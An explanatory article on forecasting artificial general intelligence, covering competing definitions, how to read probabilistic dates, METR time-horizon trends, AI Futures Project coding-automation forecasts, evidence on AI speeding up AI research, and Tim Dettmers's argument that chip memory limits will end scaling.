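# When artificial general intelligence will arrive, and who can say that it has

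## What a forecast of AGI is a forecast of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Several large companies are trying to build one, and researchers, executives and forecasters give dates for its arrival that range from "already here" to "never". The dates differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use the term for quite different machines. A date therefore means little until we know which machine the forecaster had in mind.

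As of December 2026, AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Their ability is still uneven. The AI company Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its strongest public model matched or beat human professionals on about 41% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test.

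### Where the term comes from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland that warned of a new arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. His examples included running a mine and piloting an airplane.

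The AI field got the term separately. Around 2002, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

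The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the name caught on because it suited researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess. She adds that as robots kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world, and the term came to cover what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Many later definitions therefore leave out physical work such as running a mine, which Gubrud's machine could do.

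### Four definitions and one machine

Definitions based on cognitive range compare a system's mental abilities with a person's, but they use different groups of people for the comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Google DeepMind's newest framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also has ten parts, but it places a system on the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and it sets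 no single pass mark. DeepMind's earlier scheme, "Levels of AGI", does have thresholds. The one for "Competent" is the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do instead of its faculties. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify how to measure "most" or mention price. OpenAI now relies on the idea less, judging by *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online's report on the company's rewritten principles.

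A third family is based on occupations. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably (quoted in *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term). The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The strictest version is full automation of labour, which requires that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It is a milestone in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the large survey of AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

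Cost is central to the same survey's other milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. Müller and Bostrom used "HLMI" for a much easier milestone, and both meanings appear in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND.

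Imagine a machine that does every kind of desk work better than a competent professional, costs ten times that professional's wage to run, and cannot move objects.

| Definition | Does the machine qualify? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive range (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost certainly | Neither motor skill nor price counts |
| Economic value (OpenAI) | Unclear | Whether desk work makes up "most" valuable work |
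| Most occupations (Müller and Bostrom) | Unclear | How many professions need hands |
| Every occupation (full automation of labour) | No | Surgeons, electricians and others, and also the price |
| Cost (HLMI) | No | Physical tasks, and the price even of desk tasks |

The first row is less certain than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills, but Burnell and colleagues list motor movements among the outputs of a faculty they call "generation", so a machine without a body might score lower on that faculty. Under the economic definition, the answer could change depending on whether "most" is measured by wages, hours or number of tasks.

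Price alone can move a forecast date by years. A machine with good hands that costs ten times the human wage to run still doesn't meet the HLMI definition. If its cost then halved every year, it would take a little over three years to fall below the wage. Two forecasters who agreed on the machine's abilities would therefore announce AGI about three years apart if only one of them required it to be cheaper than a human worker.

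Real claims about AGI can also be true under one definition and false under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, using several families of definition and evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It failed under three others, and under the economic family it couldn't be settled without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One author did all the selecting and scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the split follows from the wording of the definitions.

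Some scholars conclude that the term "AGI" does more harm than good. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that a shared term creates an illusion of consensus and hides disputes about what AI research ought to aim for. The psychologist Alison Gopnik went further, telling Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. These are good reasons to distrust a date that comes without a definition. They apply less to a forecast that names its milestone, because we can ask when a machine will do every task more cheaply than a person without settling what intelligence is. A common definition would not end the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training still reach very different dates from the same data.

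The same review separates three events that are often called the arrival of AGI. First a capable system exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it, then it comes into wide use, and later still it measurably changes the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so that lag is not a reliable estimate for AI. Still, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

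### How to read a date

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Her median forecast is the date by which she puts the chance of AGI arriving at 50%. Readers can learn very little from the median about how that 50% is spread over the earlier years.

Suppose a forecaster believes that, in each year from 2027 on, AGI has an 8% chance of arriving if it has not arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after two years is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, which leaves about a 15% chance that it arrives by the end of 2028. The same calculation gives the chance of arrival by the end of any later year.

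| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% |
| 2028 | 15% |
| 2030 | 28% |
| 2034 | 49% |
| 2035 | 53% |
| 2054 | 90% |

The curve crosses 50% during 2035, so her median is 2035. But she gives 2035 itself only about a 4% chance, and the single year she considers most likely is 2027. A newspaper could accurately report her view as "AGI in 2035" or as "a 15% chance of AGI within about two years". Another forecaster could have the same median but give 2028 only 2%, a difference that matters to anyone planning for the next two years.

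Published forecasts can be far more spread out than this. The combined forecast from Grace and colleagues' late-2023 survey was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, but that year need not equal the median of the respondents' own medians.

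Many forecasts are also conditional, and the most important condition is that AGI arrives at all. Suppose the forecaster above thinks there is a 20% chance that it never does, and her curve describes only the other 80%. Her chance for 2028 then drops from 15% to 12%, and her overall median moves from 2035 to 2038. A person who puts "never" above 50% has no median year. Surveys treat this possibility in different ways. One by a researcher named Etzioni included "never" as an option for superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises that survey for its coarse choice of answers. A question in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, told respondents to assume that it will exist at some point. The 2047 date is conditional on human science continuing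 without major disruption, so a large war that halted research would not prove it wrong.

Checking a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. OpenAI's charter would make a poor one, since two honest judges could disagree for years about "most economically valuable work". A usable rule specifies a test, a score, a deadline and who decides. For example, it might require an AI to score 90% on a stated exam, under a stated examiner, before 2030. A rule that anyone can check usually covers less than people mean by AGI, which makes it easier to satisfy. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates on forecasting platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

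### Compute, training and scaling

Much of the argument over when AGI will arrive concerns how much computing goes into AI. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers after each error. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Compute is the amount of computing work in either process, and researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

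Training a new model takes far more compute than running one, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. The developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. The imagined machine that costs ten times a human wage is too expensive at inference, and cheaper chips or a more efficient model could fix that without making the machine more capable.

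Scaling means building better models by using more compute and more data. It attracts forecasters because its results have been regular: over a wide range, each doubling of an input has reduced a model's error by roughly the same fraction, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. As a made-up example, if every doubling of compute cuts the error by 5%, ten doublings (about a thousand times the compute) cut it by 40%. Steady progress of this kind needs inputs that keep multiplying, which is why later arguments about chips, power and money matter so much to the dates. This error measures how well a model predicts its data, and nobody has shown how far it must fall before a machine meets any of the definitions above.

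Better algorithms also help, because they reach the same capability with less arithmetic. Effective compute combines the amount of compute used with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company uses four times as much compute as last year, and its new methods need only half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown eightfold, or three doublings. A forecast that counted only chips would miss one of those doublings.

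### The main forecasting methods

The RAND review, most of whose text language models drafted and its human authors checked, is a convenient guide to the methods. Five matter here:

- Trend extrapolation takes something measurable, such as the length of task that AI can complete, and extends its past growth into the future.
- Compute-based models estimate how much compute AGI would need, often by comparison with the human brain, and work out when developers could afford it.
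- Expert surveys ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities.
- Forecasting tournaments put questions to people, some with strong records on earlier questions, and score their answers for accuracy.
- Prediction markets let people trade on an outcome, so that the price serves as a rough probability.

Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this agreement among independent methods as a stronger signal than any one of them. The methods are probably less independent than this suggests, because traders and tournament forecasters can look up the latest survey and trend line before answering, and most of the people involved saw the same new models come out.

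## The case that AGI is a few years away

People who expect AGI within a few years point out that the length of the tasks AI can finish on its own has been growing exponentially, and that AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI. If both trends continue, they argue, companies will automate programming, then AI research, and soon afterwards nearly everything else that people do at a computer. The AGI they have in mind needs only cognitive abilities, not physical ones, and they say little about its price in most of their forecasts.

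### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, including 66 new short ones, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They proposed measuring each model by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

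METR starts by giving every task a length. This is the average time of the people who succeeded at it, or an estimate if nobody did, as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, explains. METR then records which tasks each model passes and fits a curve through the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the task's length for a person. Fitting the curve to the results gives h and b. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. A larger b means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 60 minutes and b = 1, the curve gives an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one.

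AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors, discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model has an even chance of succeeding at test tasks that take a skilled person about that long, not that it runs for five hours or can take over any five-hour job. A company that needs the work to be right four times in five would look at the 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

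### The trend in task length

METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026 it was about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, while the best horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour.

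A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year. If that pace continued from 27 hours, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours) in September 2027, and tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) in October 2028. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, they would reach the year-long tasks in mid-2030. These dates simply extend a trend, and METR does not offer them as a forecast, but they explain much of the urgency among people who follow the measurements.

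The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. When ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with realistic uncertainty about those times, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Even the larger error would move the dates by only about four months at the present pace, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate itself, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

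In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Without this assumption, and using results from 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His finding makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but most of the growth since March 2025 has been on longer tasks, where difficulty does rise with length.

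Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that capability is getting harder to measure, a problem METR had been running into all year. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR enlarged the set in January but acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the newest models still failed few of the tasks. Without enough failures, METR cannot estimate with any precision the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%.

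Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and so cost more than a million dollars. Much of the work that models still do badly also has no answer key, so people must judge it one piece at a time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

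### When companies could automate coding

To turn a time horizon into a date for AGI, a forecaster must estimate what horizon AGI requires. The most detailed public attempt is by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

The group's model first estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model then simulates how fast AI would improve once companies had it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, the forecasters estimated the Automated Coder's date from three different trends, which they call anchors:

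- The time horizon anchor extends METR's trend until it reaches a length the forecaster thinks sufficient.
- The coding uplift anchor does the same for the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.
- The revenue anchor relates the leading AI company's revenue to the capability of its models, and the forecaster guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

They prefer coding uplift because its finishing point is easier to estimate. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how much the horizon trend will accelerate, and small differences in that estimate greatly change the predicted date. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on a company's profit margins and the share of its compute that serves customers, as well as on how good its models are.

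In the simple version of the uplift calculation, the forecasters assume that the gain from AI grows exponentially. The gain is uplift minus one, because an engineer who gets no help from AI has an uplift of 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the most bullish of the three, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

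Changing one input at a time shows which of his guesses matter most.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |
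| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The finishing point matters little, although it was the reason for choosing this anchor. The present uplift matters more, and it is poorly known. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, which would mean that the gain above 1 had doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time was unusually far above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

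The full model also lets progress accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. Each forecaster weighted the three anchors and then adjusted the result by judgement. These were their August forecasts for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
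| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and cut it to 60%. All three assumed that development would go as fast as technology allows, so a law or agreement that slowed it would not prove them wrong.

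Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave nearly the same date, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because he guessed the inputs for all three. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR gave a later date using his simplified version of the model, with AI doing 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

### AI that speeds up AI research

An Automated Coder only writes software, so the short timelines depend on AI then speeding up AI research. If AI makes research 50% faster, a company makes a year's advances in eight months. Those advances produce better AI, which speeds up research again. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It could keep accelerating, or it could fade out if each new advance is harder to find than the last, or if experiments have to wait for scarce computing power.

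In November 2026 METR published the first outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at a leading company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

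Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. (If the 80% applies to the logarithm of the speed-up, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4%.

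They stress that this is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power, which does not increase when staff work faster. For example, if progress grows with the square root of research labour when compute stays fixed, making labour 1.7 times as productive raises the pace by a factor of only 1.3. Raising the pace by a factor of 1.7 would require labour to be 2.9 times as productive.

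All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" during 2027, meaning that a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call this "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" and define it as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is what they mean by AGI, and it is much harder to reach than Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of matching a well-educated adult.

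The forecasters checked the researcher forecast with several simple methods. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's own figures on the share of research tasks it has automated point to late 2027, and the trend in employees' reported uplift points to mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

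This is currently the strongest argument for AGI within about two years, but it depends heavily on one assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2, the same as the forecasters' figure for May, and there would be no sudden jump to extrapolate. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn their conclusion.

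In *Research acceleration* (2026), its report of 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, though OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

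A success rate of 46% does not necessarily mean that research goes much faster. Suppose all research consisted of such tasks, agents did 46% of them instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace. The work would take 54% as long, so research would run about 1.85 times as fast. If every project also had to pass through a stage where agents did only 25% of the work, that stage would run only a third faster and limit how much the whole project sped up. Time spent checking the agents' work and waiting for experiments lowers the figure further. OpenAI had earlier said that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human staff put in, as *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September. Such output can grow much faster than the quality of the resulting models.

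Google DeepMind's experience fits this reading. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with measurements, though both could be right if the effect is recent.

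### Why the dates moved out and back

Many forecasters lengthened their timelines in the second half of 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. Early in 2025, they had good reasons to expect a jump in progress. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, and several were training models much larger than GPT-4. Greenblatt had thought that 50% horizons might reach eight hours by August. But after GPT-5 was released, he wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Some of the apparent lengthening was a matter of wording. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that its authors had considered 2027 the most likely year, but that their median estimates were always somewhat later.

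Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project expected an Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) or early 2032 (Lifland's), but by April those dates had moved up to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR's revised task set showed faster growth than the old one, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. At a four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings his date forward by about six months. Outside the tests, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

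Some observers expected the fast growth to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributed the growth to the expansion of reinforcement learning and predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training took up a large share of compute spending. Its author's median estimate was still three years to AGI. METR's figures for November 2026 show no slowdown so far.

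These forecasts will probably move again. Forecasters revise them in response to a few months of results at a time, and in under a year Kokotajlo moved his median for the same milestone by about two years.

### What the heads of AI companies expect

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by early 2030. Company statements since then have been more aggressive, though few would make good forecasts.

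Anthropic has made the most definite prediction, which is that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. It describes this as AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, using a more precise version of the definition. The author credited Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but wished it had also made intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

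Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity usually means the point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee the results. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes the claim, which comes with no test that could settle it. OpenAI's stated goal is easier to check. In September 2026 the company said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn reported that at about the same time its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If they followed his advice, OpenAI could miss that date even if meeting it were technically possible.

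These executives see models before they are released. They also raise money from investors who hope for rapid progress, and Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The AI Futures Project treats the expectations of company researchers as weak but real evidence. If nobody inside the companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some insiders' belief that it is possible should count as evidence.

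### Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over

Nearly all the trends above come from software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This makes the tasks convenient for testing and also for training, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable signal of success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a recent acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly complains that people share a chart about software engineering as though it showed AI replacing knowledge workers in general.

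In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations for METR, which requires judgement about what is worth measuring. METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

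The strongest version of the objection uses the companies' own records. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their daily work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmark trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure, which means OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied.

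The gap is real, but its size depends heavily on the success rate. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two published bands gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate it doubles about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The same calculation puts the 80% horizon at about 15 minutes in both months. So OpenAI's agents came to succeed at many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

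Part of the shortfall may come from the tasks rather than the agents. Naam discusses whether some real assignments are impossible, for example because a file is missing or the idea was wrong. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Another reply is that Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI and Google, but outsiders cannot check this while so much of Anthropic's evidence is redacted.

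Some of this is compatible with short timelines. An AI that is excellent at checkable work and mediocre at everything else might still speed up AI research, because much of that research is writing code and running experiments with measurable results. Faster research could then produce the missing judgement and reliability. But if the lack of those qualities holds research back, progress will be slow, and the date of AGI will depend on abilities that the fastest-improving measures don't cover.

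## The argument that chips are near their physical limits

People who forecast AGI within a few years mostly assume that developers will keep getting much more computing for their money. Tim Dettmers disputed that assumption in a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, best known for compressing AI models so that they run on cheaper hardware. He argues that people who expect AGI soon treat computing as an abstract idea, when chips are physical objects and engineers have almost run out of ways to improve them.

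The AGI he has in mind is harder to build than the one in forecasts that expect AGI soon. It must do everything people can do, including physical work, which he describes as the largest part of the economy. He argues that data from the physical world costs too much to collect, and that many jobs robots still can't do, such as stitching sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth automating. These points don't apply to a machine that only does desk work, but his argument about chips, if it is right, applies to that machine too.

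### From moving data to the end of scaling

Dettmers begins by describing computation as a physical process of bringing pieces of information together and combining them. Combining them takes fewer resources as transistors shrink, but bringing them together still takes many, and by his account the amount rises with the square of the distance. His example is processor caches, which are small stores of data close to the arithmetic circuits. Large caches use the same technology as small ones but are slower because data has to travel further. Memory now fills most of the area of a chip. Dettmers thinks a manufacturer could easily make a chip that performs 10^19 operations a second, but that no memory could supply data fast enough to keep it running at that speed.

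He then says that the performance per dollar of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once. His examples are high-bandwidth memory, special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and lower precision, which means storing each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 halved the data each time, and only two halvings remain before a number is a single bit. Dettmers, whose own research covers this question, thinks 4 bits is already about the best compromise. His chronology is loose, since Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 already had three of the features he lists, but he is right that precision can't keep being halved.

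The last part of the argument is that linear progress needs exponential resources. Suppose each equal step in an AI's ability takes ten times as much compute as the last. If chips also provide ten times as much compute per dollar by each new step, every step costs the same. If chips stop improving, a step that costs $1 billion is followed by steps that cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Dettmers believes AI has moved from the first situation to the second. "We have maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left," he wrote. He expected some further gains from better design of whole racks of chips, but thought these would run out in 2026 or 2027.

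Dettmers also doubts that better algorithms will add much to effective compute, because he considers the transformer, the design behind most language models, close to physically optimal. This is hard to reconcile with his praise elsewhere in the essay for the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which he says matched the performance of the best models with far fewer resources. If they can do that, large gains were available without better chips. He could reply that catching up is easier than advancing, but then we would need to know how much of the gap between a small company and a large one comes from hardware.

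### Why memory holds a chip back

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To produce each token, the chip reads the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and does roughly two operations with each. For example, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, could run on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory and can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

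- Reading the weights takes 70 billion ÷ 3.35 trillion seconds, or about 21 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic takes 140 billion ÷ 2,000 trillion seconds, or about 0.07 milliseconds.

The chip takes 300 times as long to read the weights as to compute with them. Making its arithmetic ten times faster would not speed it up in practice, but doubling its memory speed would double how fast it produces text. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, says in an interview transcribed in StationLM's *Reiner Pope* that this reading time is a lower bound on how quickly a model can respond.

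Companies avoid much of the problem by serving many requests together (batching), so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. The table assumes that the chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two limits its speed.

| Requests served together | Reading | Arithmetic | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | 48 |
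| 100 | 21 ms | 7 ms | 48 | 4,800 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 21 ms | 48 | 14,300 |
| 1,000 | 21 ms | 70 ms | 14 | 14,300 |

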